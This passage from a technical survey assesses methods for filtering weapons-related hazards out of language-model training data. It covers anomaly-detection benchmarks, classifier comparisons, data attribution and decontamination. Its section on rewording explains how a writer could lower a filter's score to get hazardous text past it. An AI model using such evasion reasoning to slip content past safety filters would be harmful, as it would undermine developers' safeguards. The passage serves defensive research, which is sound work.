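| Ordinary text messages | Spam | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Emails from two Enron accounts | Emails from many other accounts | 0.93 | 0.79 |
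| Psychology abstracts | Abstracts from six other fields | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| Positive sentences from film reviews | Negative sentences | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Posts to 19 newsgroups | For-sale notices | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| Positive film reviews | Negative film reviews | 0.73 | 0.57 |

The film reviews are the clearest test of topic overlap, because both groups share a subject and a source. An average embedding does little better than guessing on them. The newsgroup result probably has more to do with the variety of the normal text, which covers 19 subjects, so little looks out of place. A notice selling a computer part, for example, shares much of its vocabulary with the hardware groups. A web corpus is far more varied than 19 newsgroups.

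In the psychology abstracts, every anomaly comes from another discipline, yet the average AUC is 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. Separating a hazardous paper from harmless ones in the same discipline would presumably be harder.

One result appears to contradict this pattern. On Yelp reviews, with negative reviews as the anomalies, *NLP-ADBench* reports an AUC of 0.945 for LUNAR, a neural network that builds on nearest-neighbour distances. It also reports an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.45. About 17% of the test reviews were anomalies, and at that rate an AUC of 0.945 implies an area of at least 0.57. Either one figure is wrong or the test set differed from its description. The scores for a collection of texts expressing different emotions are inconsistent in the same way, so neither result is good evidence that detectors can find anomalies that share a topic with the normal texts.

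A language model that reads text directly can sometimes detect unusual examples better than methods that use embeddings. Xiao and Fan put 100 normal examples in a prompt and asked two models of seven or eight billion parameters to score new texts for any deviation in topic, intent, style or meaning. Mistral, one of the two, reached 0.73 on full film reviews and 0.82 on single sentences. No embedding method in the same small-scale comparison exceeded 0.56 on either.

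The other model, Llama 3, scored 0.81 on sentences but 0.50 on full reviews, which is no better than guessing. Across all 12 datasets, the prompted models averaged 0.56 and 0.55, while the best embedding method averaged 0.81. The contrast between praise and criticism is also easy to infer from examples, whereas a hundred harmless chemistry papers would give a model much less indication that it should look for danger.

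### Spam, false claims and abuse

The six datasets of Cao and colleagues are closer to content moderation, although none contains hazardous technical text. The scores below are the best any combination reached after a search over detector settings.

| Anomalies | Number of anomalies | Best AUC |
|---|---:|---:|
| Email spam | 146 | 0.97 |
| False claims about COVID-19 | 53 | 0.95 |
| Spam text messages | 144 | 0.89 |
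| False political statements | 62 | 0.79 |
| Offensive tweets | 21 | 0.65 |
| Hate speech | 124 | 0.64 |

Cao and colleagues attribute the good results on spam to surface features such as links, garbled spelling and repeated patterns. Hate speech and offensive tweets were scattered among the normal ones in the embedding space. The score of 0.65 for offensive tweets is weak evidence of any detection ability, because it was the best of 64 combinations and, with only 21 positives, has a standard error of about 0.07.

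A weapons protocol written in ordinary scientific prose is more like the hate speech than the spam, because its wording may not look unusual. But hate speech often depends on sarcasm or on a conversation outside the detector's input, while a protocol's content is usually explicit, so a detector might do better on protocols if its encoder captured what the procedure does.

*TAD-Bench* also leaves the anomalies in the training data, as a developer with an unvetted corpus would have to. On spam text messages, nearest-neighbour detection with OpenAI's largest embedding model had an AUC of 0.17, far worse than guessing. Cao and colleagues found that the spam messages formed compact clusters, so each had other spam close by. This probably explains the low AUC, and copied documents are hard to detect for the same reason.

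### Why a high AUC can be useless

Anomalies are far more common in these tests than hazards are likely to be in a corpus. They make up about 3–5% of the texts in *TAD-Bench*, roughly 10–17% of the test data in *NLP-ADBench* and 12–63% in *Text-ADBench*. The median across the 57 datasets in *ADBench* (2022), a general benchmark with few text datasets, is 5%, which is 50,000 times a rate of one in a million. The *Text-ADBench* test sets hold about 378,000 texts in total, so at a rate of one in a million they would more likely than not contain no anomalies.

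AUC does not depend on prevalence, so a detector could keep its score of 0.95 when anomalies become this rare. But two detectors with that score can produce very different results. In the earlier corpus of 400 million documents, 400 of them hazardous, one detector might rank 380 of the hazards above every benign document and the other 20 below everything else. The developer could then delete those 380 without losing any benign documents. Another detector might rank 20 million benign documents first and all 400 hazards immediately after them. Its AUC is also 0.95, but the developer would have to delete 20 million benign documents before reaching the first hazard.

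A more typical detector falls between these extremes. Suppose the scores of hazardous and benign documents follow two bell curves of equal width, again with an AUC of 0.95.

| False-positive rate | Hazards caught, of 400 | Benign documents flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| 25% | 380 | 100 million |
| 1% | 200 | 4 million |
| 9 in a million | 10 | 3,600 |

AUC averages over every possible false-positive rate, including high ones that no developer would accept. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is more sensitive to false alarms near the top of the ranking. For example, *NLP-ADBench* reports that DATE had an AUC of 0.94 on spam text messages but an AUPRC of only 0.61. AUPRC also depends on prevalence. About a tenth of those test messages were spam, so the 0.61 can't be used as an estimate for a corpus where positives are far rarer.

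The most informative measure would be recall at a fixed, very low false-positive rate. Neither recall nor the false-positive rate depends on how many anomalies the experimenter put in the test set, so a developer could use them to calculate precision for any assumed prevalence. None of the three text benchmarks reports this measure. Arora, Huang and He do report the false-positive rate at 95% recall, which is the share of ordinary text a developer would lose in order to catch 95% of the anomalies.

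Measuring a very low false-positive rate takes a lot of benign text. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 330,000 benign documents with no false alarms to show that the rate is below 9 in a million. The largest test set in *NLP-ADBench* has about 105,000 normal texts, but developers can add benign text much more easily than hazardous examples.

### Positive-unlabelled learning on text

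None of these benchmarks measures how much a few labelled positives would improve detection. FATE, the third specialised method in *NLP-ADBench*, normally learns from a few labelled anomalies, but the experimenters adapted it to train on normal text alone.

Khan and Madden note that positive-unlabelled learning has a long history in document classification. They give the example of a classifier that finds personal homepages on the web. Homepages are easy to collect for training. The classifier uses unlabelled pages in place of hand-picked negative examples, which are likely to reflect the collector's preconceptions.

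Many of the early methods had two steps. In one that Zavitsanos and Paliouras describe, the developer hides some labelled positives, called "spies", among the unlabelled documents and trains a simple classifier that treats all the unlabelled documents as negative. The developer then takes the unlabelled documents that score lower than the spies as reliable negatives and uses them as the negative examples for a second classifier. Other methods find the reliable negatives by using words typical of the positives, or by comparing each document with an average positive one.

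Zavitsanos and Paliouras point out that these methods need enough labelled positives for the first step to work. A developer with 20 labelled hazards who used five as spies would have 15 left to learn from, and the five spies would determine which documents counted as safe. The first step would also help very little, because at a prevalence of one in a million, almost any random document is already a reliable negative.

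The experiments described earlier had far more favourable conditions than a developer looking for weapons protocols would have. Elkan and Noto, for instance, started with over 2,000 labelled positive examples. The developer may have none, and would need substitutes before using any of these methods.

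## Experiments with filters built from substitute examples

Chen and colleagues had no labelled examples when they built Anthropic's filter for weapons-related text, so they compared classifiers on documents written by the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The hazardous documents were answers to questions from the WMDP benchmark, written by a version of the model without the usual refusals. The harmless ones were Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a general exam benchmark.

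### Five kinds of classifier

The team tried five kinds of classifier, some of them in two versions.

| Classifier | How it scores a document | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on a policy | A small language model, trained on labelled harmful and harmless text, estimates how likely harm is | Affordable for a whole corpus |
| Prompted with a policy | Claude 3.5 Sonnet reads the policy and flags content that violates it | Too high for a whole corpus |
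| Loss comparison | Two language models predict the text, one of them specialised in hazardous text | High, since it also uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Word pairs | A simple model combines learned values for words and pairs of neighbouring words | Far below the small language model |
| Named entities | A program counts how densely listed names occur | Lowest |

The policy, which Anthropic calls a constitution, describes in words what counts as harmful. The prompted classifier needs only this policy. The fine-tuned one also needs labelled examples, for which Chen and colleagues refer to earlier Anthropic work on defending models against jailbreaks.

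The prompted classifier had the highest F1 score on the machine-written test documents, at 0.96. The fine-tuned classifier reached 0.94, and the others scored lower. Chen and colleagues did not score the list of names, because they designed it to catch only some kinds of harm.

These scores are useful for comparing classifiers but not for predicting precision in a corpus. If the test set was evenly split and the best classifier had precision and recall of 0.96, its false-positive rate would be 4%. At a prevalence of one in a million, only about one flagged document in 42,000 would be hazardous.

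### Comparing the losses of two models

Loss comparison needs a base model, which has learned from general text, and what Chen and colleagues call a canary model, which specialises in hazardous text. They made one canary by fine-tuning a base model on harmful documents and another by putting harmful documents in the prompt of a model without refusals. Both models then predict the document under test. If L is the average loss per token, the score is

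s(x) = L_base(x) − L_canary(x) = (1/T) log [p_canary(x) / p_base(x)],

where T is the number of tokens. A document gets a high score if the canary predicts it much better than the base model does. Chen and colleagues credit the method to Mindermann and colleagues (2022), and the idea goes back at least to Moore and Lewis (2010).

The subtraction addresses a weakness of one-class methods. A language model trained on ordinary text predicts bell-ringing notation badly, so a filter based on loss alone flags it. The canary also predicts it badly, so the two losses roughly cancel and the score stays near zero. In the terms used earlier, the base model estimates the density of the corpus, f, and the canary estimates the density of its own training examples, q. The score therefore estimates the logarithm of q/f, averaged over the tokens. If the canary's examples were a fair sample of hazardous documents,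 ranking documents by this score would be close to the best possible method.

The method needs no benign labels, because the base model replaces them, but it needs hazardous text, or substitutes for it, to make the canary. It is a form of positive-unlabelled learning and, like other such methods, is weak at detecting kinds of hazard that the examples leave out. If the examples are good, the canary is itself a model specialised in weapons, which the developer has to keep secure.

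Averaging over the document can also rank a page with a short hazardous passage below a harmless page. Suppose a web page of 5,000 tokens contains a hazardous passage of 200 tokens, and the canary's loss on the passage is lower than the base model's by 1 per token. If the two models have equal loss on the rest, the page scores 0.04. A harmless chemistry page on which the canary's loss is lower by 0.1 per token throughout scores 0.1.

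### When the best classifier made the worst filter

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so Chen and colleagues scanned it with the small fine-tuned classifier. They also tested adding the list of names as a parallel check and, separately, adding the prompted classifier as a second step. To compare the filters, they trained models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. They filled each filtered dataset from a larger pool to match the document count of its unfiltered counterpart.

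Adding the list of names did not consistently help, possibly because the fine-tuned classifier already caught most of the documents containing them. Adding the prompted classifier, which had the highest test score, made the filter fail, and the resulting models scored slightly higher on WMDP than models trained on unfiltered data.

Chen and colleagues suggest that real web documents differ from the machine-written ones in the test. They also suspect that the definition of harm is too subtle to put into a prompt and easier to learn from labelled examples. The way they made the test documents supports the first explanation. Every hazardous document was a direct answer to a question about weapons-related knowledge, while a web page may mention the same fact in passing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the answers and was also the prompted classifier that judged them.

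The two-step design may also have contributed. If the prompted classifier only rechecked documents that the first classifier had flagged, it could return documents to the corpus but not remove any more. If it returned most of the hazardous ones, the filtered corpus would have differed little from the unfiltered one, and a slightly higher WMDP score could be due to chance. That would mean the prompted classifier had low recall on real documents, despite its F1 score of 0.96.

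Filtering with the fine-tuned classifier alone reduced the model's hazardous knowledge. At the chosen threshold, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8% (±0.4 points each). Guessing on the four-option questions gives 25%, so the margin over guessing fell by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Scores on general knowledge, chemistry and biology, prose and code did not drop significantly. Results on mathematics were noisy.

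Two thirds of the margin remained, and the experiment does not show why. The classifier may have missed hazardous documents. Models may also be able to answer some of the questions by using harmless science or ruling out unlikely options.

Staff also read samples of the flagged documents and found that they matched the content the team wanted to remove. This is evidence of good precision but not of good recall.

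This work used WMDP questions as prompts for the hazardous test documents, and WMDP scores both to choose the best filter and to measure the final result. The filter may have reduced weapons knowledge that WMDP doesn't test by more or less than a third. Choosing the threshold after seeing the results could also have made the reduction look larger than it would in a new experiment.

### Medicine as a stand-in for weapons

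Rathi and Radford used a substitute subject, medicine, instead of substitute documents because they could not afford to train models large enough to show measurable dangerous abilities. They tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology. Their definition of medicine followed the topics in three exam benchmarks. It included virology, immunology and clinical treatment, but left out psychiatry, public health and childcare.

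They also filtered individual tokens. Only about 23% of the documents in their corpus of educational web pages contained no medical tokens. Their document classifier labelled 18% of documents as medical, and only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Removing whole documents therefore discards a lot of harmless text and still leaves scattered medical passages in the rest of the corpus.

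Labels for single tokens are hard to obtain, so Rathi and Radford derived them from a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a language model's internal activity as a few active features out of many thousands. Many of these features correspond to a recognisable subject. The autoencoder they used represents the activity of Gemma 2 9B, an open language model, with about 16,000 features. One language model wrote a short description of each feature, and another classified the description as medical or not. Rathi and Radford then dropped features with unreliable descriptions, which left 600 medical features.

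Rathi and Radford counted a token as medical if at least two of these features were at least four standard deviations more active on it than usual. They required two because a general health feature may also respond to biochemistry. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens on which any medical feature was active, so that all of "insert the catheter" would count as medical and not just the last word. They set these rules mostly by looking at the results.

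Running a model of 9 billion parameters over the entire corpus would have taken too much compute, so the researchers used it to label 8.2 million tokens and trained a much smaller classifier on them. This classifier combines two language models, one reading left to right and the other right to left, and a simple linear classifier labels each token from their combined output. The right-to-left model is useful because whether "virus", for example, refers to a disease or to computer security may depend on the words after it.

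An early version, with 61 million parameters in each direction, had an F1 score of 0.880 on web text, and the largest version reached 0.894. ModernBERT-large, a general-purpose model with 395 million parameters, reached 0.812. These scores measure agreement with the autoencoder's labels, which contain errors.

Rathi and Radford also attribute part of their success to training the classifier's language models on medical articles. The evidence for this is weak, since making half of the training text medical raised F1 from 0.830 to 0.834 on the main validation set but lowered it from 0.880 to 0.877 on web text. A developer concerned about weapons would also have no comparable collection of articles to train on.

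Removing medical tokens from the training data left the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, no better at predicting medical text than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Filtering whole documents instead had a smaller effect, equivalent to training with about one thirtieth of the computation. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored close to chance.

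Token removal also made the knowledge harder to restore. Based on the ratios that Rathi and Radford report for their largest models, an attacker would need about nine times as much medical fine-tuning text after token removal as after document filtering. Glarou and Jaggi repeated this comparison with models of about one billion parameters and found a factor of only 2.2. The two results are compatible because Glarou and Jaggi used smaller models and different filtering rates, but they show that how much token removal helps depends on the set-up.

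In these experiments, unlike Anthropic's, better classifiers made better filters. Rathi and Radford used each of their classifiers to remove 20% of the tokens, then trained models on the rest. Filtering with higher-scoring classifiers reduced medical knowledge more for the same loss of other knowledge. An important difference is that Rathi and Radford could test their classifiers on pages from the corpus they were filtering, because medicine is common there. A developer looking for one document in a million cannot assemble such a test by sampling.

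### Weak labels, wrong labels and low thresholds

Labels for real hazards would probably be worse than those for medicine. Rathi and Radford tested whether a strong classifier can overcome this by learning from a weak one. They used up to half of the labelled data to train a classifier built on a 13-million-parameter model, which then labelled the other half. A classifier built on a 224-million-parameter model learned from those labels. The strong classifier was better than the weak one at labelling tokens but consistently worse at labelling whole documents.

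This is a problem for document filters, the kind developers usually build. One possible reason is that each document provides one label but hundreds of tokens, so a token classifier has many more chances to average out its teacher's mistakes. The weak teacher had still learned from labels for the right subject, whereas a classifier trained on poor substitutes may learn from labels that are consistently accurate but for the wrong kind of text.

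In another experiment, Rathi and Radford had a language model label documents or sentences, then gave every token the label of its document or sentence. Token classifiers trained on these labels were only slightly worse than those trained on the autoencoder's labels. A developer may therefore be able to build a token filter from document-level substitutes.

To measure the cost of errors, Rathi and Radford took the output of their best classifier and flipped some of the labels at random. If a classifier has accuracy a, and a share r of its labels are flipped, the error rate becomes

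1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a).

The classifier had an accuracy of 0.89, so flipping 5% of the labels raises the error rate from 11% to about 15%. Even small increases in errors made the filter much less effective when there were few to begin with, but this effect weakened as errors became more common.

Random flips are a convenient but unrealistic model of classifier error, because they let through a small share of every kind of medical text. A classifier built from substitutes would more likely catch nearly all of the text that resembles the substitutes and miss most of some other kind. At the same error rate, a model trained on the filtered data would then learn little about the first kind and a great deal about the second.

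Lowering the threshold can compensate for classifier errors. When Rathi and Radford removed a larger share of tokens, models came closer to the ideal of poor medical and good general knowledge, provided they were large enough to learn the rest from the remaining text, but general performance also fell. Rathi and Radford conclude that even a poor classifier can make an effective filter, but they only varied the threshold of their best classifier and did not repeat the experiment with a poor one. A lower threshold catches documents that score just below the old one. If the classifier scores a type of hazard as entirely harmless, the developer would have to delete most of the corpus to remove it.

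### A nuclear classifier built from indicators

People who can recognise dangerous text about nuclear weapons are often not allowed to share it. Anthropic instead based its classifier for nuclear conversations on a list of indicators from the National Nuclear Security Administration. Agency staff had spent a year testing Claude models in a secure environment, and they wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's engineers could see. According to Anthropic, it ran synthetic prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the agency, which checked the labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

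FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the company generated more than 300 test prompts to avoid using private conversations. The synthetic prompts therefore protected the agency's secrets as well as the users'.

The classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts with no false alarms and was right about 96.2% of all prompts. These figures are consistent only if about 73% of the 300 prompts were concerning, which leaves about 80 benign ones. By the rule of three, 80 benign prompts without a false alarm are compatible with a false-positive rate of up to nearly 4%. Repeated adjustment may also have fitted the classifier to this kind of prompt, and Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that the company used synthetic prompts for training as well as testing.

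In use, a second system that summarises several flagged conversations together recognised the classifier's false alarms about the Middle East as harmless. There was also some evidence that the classifier could detect real cases, because it flagged deliberately concerning prompts from Anthropic staff who were testing Claude and did not know about the classifier. But those prompts were also imitations, written by people trying to sound dangerous.

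Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that the classifier is pointless if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. The objection applies even more directly to corpus filters, because if the secrets were kept, the corpus contains nothing for the filter to remove. A filter is useful against leaked secrets, hazardous information that was never secret, and harmless-looking facts that become dangerous in combination. The last two are hard for an outsider to recognise, so indicators from people with classified knowledge could help most with those. Nobody has published a test of such indicators on training documents.

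### Tracing hazardous answers back to documents

All the methods so far judge a document by its content. Data attribution instead starts from a model's behaviour and estimates which training examples caused it. This could catch text that teaches a dangerous ability without looking dangerous. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their classifier might miss such text.

A common version compares gradients. The gradient of the loss on a document determines how a training step on that document would change the model's parameters. Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, score a training example z against a set of unsafe target texts D by

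influence(z) = η · cos(∇ℓ(D), ∇ℓ(z)),

where ℓ is the loss, ∇ℓ its gradient and η the average learning rate. The score is high when training on z would push the parameters in the same direction as training on the unsafe texts.

Pan and colleagues hid 97 unsafe exchanges among about 41,800 examples of chat data, a prevalence of 0.23%. Tracing from the model's own unsafe answers worked badly, because most words in a long harmful answer are ordinary and obscure the signal from the harmful ones. They therefore used known unsafe training examples as the target. To find these, they ran a safety classifier over the data, which produced fewer than 200 candidates, and had people remove the false alarms. The method improved on existing detectors by up to 7.5% in area under the precision-recall curve. But it needs a classifier that can already find some of the unsafe examples, and finding them is most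 of the difficulty at a prevalence of one in a million.

Deleting whole documents by influence can also be ineffective. In 2025, Coalson, Bae and colleagues reported that standard influence methods failed to find the records that made a model toxic. According to the summary in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), dropping the 10% of documents with the highest scores reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Dropping half of all documents reduced it by 33% and made the model noticeably worse at predicting text. As in the work on medicine, it was more useful to target units smaller than a document. Coalson and colleagues penalised the model for learning from the 2% of tokens most associated with toxicity, which cut toxicity to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level.

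Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) ran the test closest to weapons knowledge in *Bergson*, which describes a software library for attribution. They took one of the models that O'Brien and colleagues had trained on filtered text, fine-tuned it on biology text related to WMDP, and traced its performance on the benchmark back to individual tokens. Removing the 10% of tokens with the highest scores and retraining raised the loss on the benchmark by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10%. The attribution clearly found tokens that mattered, but 85% of the training text came from the target subject, so the test did not involve searching for rare documents.

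That experiment used a compute-intensive method that works backwards through the entire training run. Quirke and colleagues compared it with methods that need less compute by retraining a small model 400 times on different subsets of the data. The compute-intensive method's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the actual results, compared with 0.18 to 0.39 for three of the others. One of those three was designed for very large training sets. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* describes tracing the outputs of a model with 8 billion parameters to a corpus of over 160 billion tokens, so tracing at that scale is feasible. But a ranking with a correlation of about 0.2 would be a poor basis for finding 400 documents among 400 million.

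Attribution does not always work better than reading the text. In a forum post, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Fine-tuning on the mixture made a model give misaligned answers to 18.7% of unrelated questions. For each method, they then removed the 6,000 examples it ranked highest and trained again.

| Method | Share of the bad examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
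|---|---:|---:|
| Random removal | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| Influence estimated from gradients | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Changes in the model's internal activity | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Linear classifier on internal activity | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language model reading each example | 97.3% | 0.0% |

The linear classifier also relied on substitutes, since it learned from machine-written examples of good and bad behaviour. For broader habits, such as telling users that their feelings are valid, removing the highest-ranked examples mostly worked no better than removing random ones. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had acquired most of these habits before fine-tuning, which only brought them out. However, fine-tuning did seem to teach the model to validate feelings, and filtering still failed to remove that habit.

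Attribution did better in other comparisons. In *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for these methods, removing 30 training examples chosen by attribution made models safer than removing 30 chosen by a safety classifier, in at least one of its settings. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) traced misaligned behaviour using half of its evaluation questions and got the same results as with all of them, which suggests that the questions need not cover everything in the final test. All of these experiments used fine-tuning data, which contains few examples, each with a strong effect.

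*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) ranked about 378,000 training examples for $30 with a linear classifier on internal activity, $320 with gradients and $500 with a language model as judge. If costs grew in proportion, ranking 400 million documents of similar length would take roughly $32,000, $340,000 and $530,000 respectively, all of which a large developer could afford.

A more serious difficulty is that attribution works only after a model has acquired the relevant ability. The developer has to train a model on the unfiltered corpus, trace its hazardous answers, then train again. A smaller first model would take less compute, but it may not acquire the ability. Matlin and colleagues point out that attribution is unreliable when a model scores close to chance on the target benchmark. Chen and colleagues' unfiltered model scored 33.7%, against a chance level of 25%, so it would have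 been a weak starting point.

### What each method assumes about the target

All of these filters rely on knowledge of the target. They differ in the form that knowledge takes and, as a result, in what they are likely to miss.

| Method | Knowledge of the target | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted policy classifier | A written description of harm | Harm that the policy describes vaguely or not at all |
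| Fine-tuned policy classifier | A description and labelled examples | Text unlike the examples |
| Loss comparison | Hazardous documents or substitutes | Text unlike those documents |
| Named entities | A list of names | Hazardous text without those names |
| Sparse-autoencoder labels | A large model with recognisable features for the subject | Subjects too rare to have features of their own |
| Nuclear indicators | Warning signs from people with classified knowledge | Cases that the indicators do not cover |
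| Attribution | A model with the ability, and questions or examples that reveal it | Text behind abilities that nobody tested |

A description is the easiest of these to obtain lawfully, because an expert can write one without sharing any hazardous documents. However, the classifier that relied on a description, the second step of Anthropic's filter, performed worst in the only published test on a real corpus. One failure with a 2024 model is not conclusive, and newer language models may follow a written policy much better. But a developer could not test this with machine-written documents, because the failed classifier did best on those.

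Most of these methods also depend on an earlier language model that already contains the hazardous or specialist knowledge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could write the hazardous test documents only because it contained that knowledge, and Gemma's autoencoder had 600 medical features because Gemma had been trained on a great deal of medical text. Rathi and Radford note that their labels came from models far more capable than the ones they were training, and that such a gap becomes harder to find as models grow. If developers successfully filter weapons material from their corpora, later models will also be worse at writing substitute examples and recognising hazards, unless someone keeps an unfiltered model for this purpose.

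The substitutes differ from real hazardous text in several ways that affect how a filter performs. The difference in prevalence is clearest for medicine. 18% of documents are labelled medical, which is 180,000 times the rate of a hazard at one in a million, so a filter that removes a fifth of the corpus removes mostly medical documents. Medicine is also a whole subject with its own vocabulary, whereas a weapons filter has to remove certain documents within a subject and keep similar ones.

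Machine-written documents, by contrast, resemble the target in subject but not in form. An answer to an exam question is short, explicit and complete, while real documents may be long, badly scanned or mostly about something else, with the dangerous part in a table or an appendix. A classifier trained on such answers can learn to recognise a confident explanation of a weapons topic and still miss a laboratory report that never mentions weapons.

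The harmless substitutes matter just as much. Chen and colleagues contrasted answers about weapons-related knowledge with answers to ordinary chemistry and biology questions, and the two are relatively easy to tell apart. The benign documents that are hard to distinguish from hazardous ones are expert papers on dangerous pathogens, histories of weapons programmes and news reports about arms control. The nuclear classifier's false alarms came from such news reports, which its synthetic test had not prepared it for. Developers can lawfully collect thousands of hard benign documents from the web, so this part of the mismatch is the easiest to fix.

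## Tests of detection when text is reworded

A filter built from exam answers or scientific papers has to recognise the same content in whatever wording the corpus contains. Most of the variation comes from ordinary differences between sources. One laboratory technique may appear in a journal article, a lecture transcript, a forum thread and a Portuguese textbook. Developers add to the variation by having language models rewrite web pages to produce more training text. A few people may also deliberately disguise a document to get it past a filter or a website's moderators.

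Developers can sample text that has been reworded for ordinary reasons, and they know what instructions their own rewriting models received. Rewording meant to disguise content is harder to prepare for, because the person doing it can react to the filter.

### Why every detector is exposed

A blocklist detects only text that contains its terms. For their blocklist, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model extract terms from 15,231 scientific papers and kept 6,178 of those terms. A Portuguese translation of one of the papers would contain few of them, and a popular account might use everyday words instead.

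Classifiers learn the style of their training examples as well as the content. O'Brien and colleagues warn that their expert-labelled documents were almost all scientific papers, so a classifier trained on them may work less well on other kinds of text. Quality filters have already made mistakes with reworded text. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a report on one of NVIDIA's language models, found that the developers' quality classifiers gave high scores to some of the adverts and everyday chat in web pages they had machine-translated into English.

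One-class scores can change with the wording even if the content stays the same.

Rewording does not always defeat a simple filter. O'Brien and colleagues tested their blocklist on about 9,800 documents on the topics they wanted to remove. Three quarters of these were papers that a model had rewritten as lectures, exams or articles. The blocklist caught 98% of all the documents, so it caught at least 97% of the rewritten ones, even if every miss was among them. The technical terms had mostly survived the rewriting. But the blocklist also flagged more than half of the harmless documents in the test, and the rewriting was not intended to avoid the technical terms.

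### Can a writer always lower the score?

Suppose a writer wants to convey some content m, and W(m) is the set of all texts that convey it. If s(x) is the novelty score of text x, the lowest score available to the writer is

min s(x), over all x in W(m).

The first draft is in W(m), so the minimum score over W(m) can't be higher than the first draft's score and will usually be lower. If that minimum is below the filter's threshold, at least one version of the document gets through. This applies to any score that depends on wording, including a classifier's.

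W(m) excludes most texts, because a hazardous document is useful only if a reader, or a model in training, can still recover the materials, the quantities and the order of the steps. A detector that responded only to this content would give every text in W(m) the same score, so rewording would not help a text evade detection.

The reply is sound, but it doesn't resolve the objection to one-class methods. Topic overlap would remain a problem even for a detector that responded only to content. The practical question is how close existing detectors come to doing that.

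### Reworded exam questions in training data

The closest problem with measured results is decontamination, the removal of benchmark questions from training data. A model trained on those questions gets an inflated score, so developers search for them, usually by looking for runs of words or characters that appear in both the benchmark and the training data. GPT-3's developers, for example, treated a run of 13 matching tokens as contamination.

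Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, compared this method with several alternatives. For each of three exam subjects, they built 100 pairs of a question and its reworded version and 100 pairs of unrelated questions. The table gives the range of F1 scores across the three subjects.

| Detector | Unchanged questions | Reworded in English | Translated into Chinese |
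|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Shared run of ten words | 0.82–1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| English embeddings | 0.98–1.00 | 0.81–0.99 | 0–0.18 |
| Multilingual embeddings | 0.94–1.00 | 0.11–0.99 | 0.94–1.00 |
| Embedding search, then a language model as judge | 1.00 | 0.94–0.97 | 0.95–0.99 |

The zero scores for word overlap in English make it look weaker than it is, because Yang and colleagues chose rewordings without long shared phrases. The multilingual embeddings worked well on algebra and sociology but missed about nine in ten reworded history questions. Yang and colleagues used the same similarity threshold for every subject and found that no single threshold suited all three.

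The rewording preserved the content of the exam questions. A 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model answered 54.8% of the original questions correctly before fine-tuning on the reworded versions and 85.9% afterwards.

Reworded questions also appear in datasets by accident. Yang and colleagues found that CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 machine-written programming exercises, contained rewordings of 21 of the 164 problems in a popular coding benchmark.

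Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, used a looser definition of a duplicate, counting any training example that, once learned, was enough to solve a test question, however different the wording. They searched all of the fine-tuning data and 1% of the pretraining data of Olmo 3, an open language model, using an embedding search to select candidates and a language model to judge them. They found duplicates for 76% of the problems in a competitive programming benchmark and for every problem in a benchmark of basic programming tasks.

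Published decontamination methods removed few of these duplicates. The best single method removed 6.5% for the competition problems and 0.3% for the basic tasks, and all the methods together removed 10.9% and 0.6%. Olmo's developers had already decontaminated the data, so the easiest matches were probably gone. Many of the duplicates were presumably written by people who solved a common task independently and had never seen the benchmark. That makes them a fair comparison for ordinary variety on the web, where two authors may describe the same procedure without copying each other.

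Embedding similarity alone was a rough guide to duplicates. Between 60% and 85% of the sampled pairs with a similarity above 0.8 were real duplicates, but almost none of the least similar candidates were. Fine-tuning the model on the nearest non-duplicates hardly improved its scores. A filter that deleted everything close to a hazardous topic would therefore remove a lot of text that teaches little about the hazard.

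The language model was a better judge. Spiesberger and colleagues checked it against 190 pairs they had labelled by hand. It recognised at least 96% of the exact or equivalent pairs but missed 30% of the competition pairs in which one task was part of the other. It also accepted up to 5.5% of the pairs that were not duplicates. That rate is tolerable when checking a hundred candidates per question, but on 400 million documents it would produce 22 million false alarms.

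Another option, which takes less compute, is to make word matching more flexible. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) presents a search tool that finds matches despite substituted, added or missing words, and usually takes under 0.3 seconds to search 1.4 trillion tokens. Exact matching had flagged 338 of 2,564 benchmark questions, and the flexible search flagged another 36. A manual check confirmed 29 of these. Some differed from the original only by a comma or a number. The tool compares individual words, so it can't match "U.S." with "United States", and it would presumably miss most thorough rewordings.

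Word overlap is still the usual check for large corpora. *Think Twice* (2026) describes matching 13-token runs across an 805-billion-token corpus. *IronLLM* (2026) reports using word overlap on the pretraining corpus, and embeddings, a model judge and human inspection only on the smaller fine-tuning set. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) also combines word matching with embeddings and a model judge, again on data for later training stages. Word overlap remains the usual choice for large corpora partly because the other methods take more compute. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, adds that the judge method depends on the quality of the judging model.

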